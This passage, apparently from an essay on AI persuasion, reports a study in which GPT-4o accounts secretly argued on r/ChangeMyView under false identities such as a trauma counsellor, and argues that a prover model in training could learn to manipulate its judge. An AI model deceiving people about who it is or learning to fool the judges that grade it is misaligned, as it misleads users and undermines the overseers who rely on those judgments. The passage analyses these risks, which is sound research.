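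But Linch also describes a case in which AI was more persuasive in real use than in a test. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds, while contractors in an OpenAI test had placed the same model's arguments at about the 78th. The accounts also used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the result fits Tadepalli's explanation, since people on this forum have asked to hear opposing arguments.

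A judge used in training is an even more captive audience than a study participant, because it reads every argument to the end and always gives a verdict. The prover can also try thousands of arguments on the same judge and learn from each result, which no campaign can do with a voter. The lack of visible effects in elections is therefore little reason to think judges are safe from manipulation.

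It is better evidence about what a model could do with such skills after training. A model that has learned to fool a judge has not necessarily learned to influence people who would rather ignore it. But many people choose to read what a model writes, or have to. GPT-4o's users started the conversations themselves, and people who review AI-written code or research have to read it for their job.
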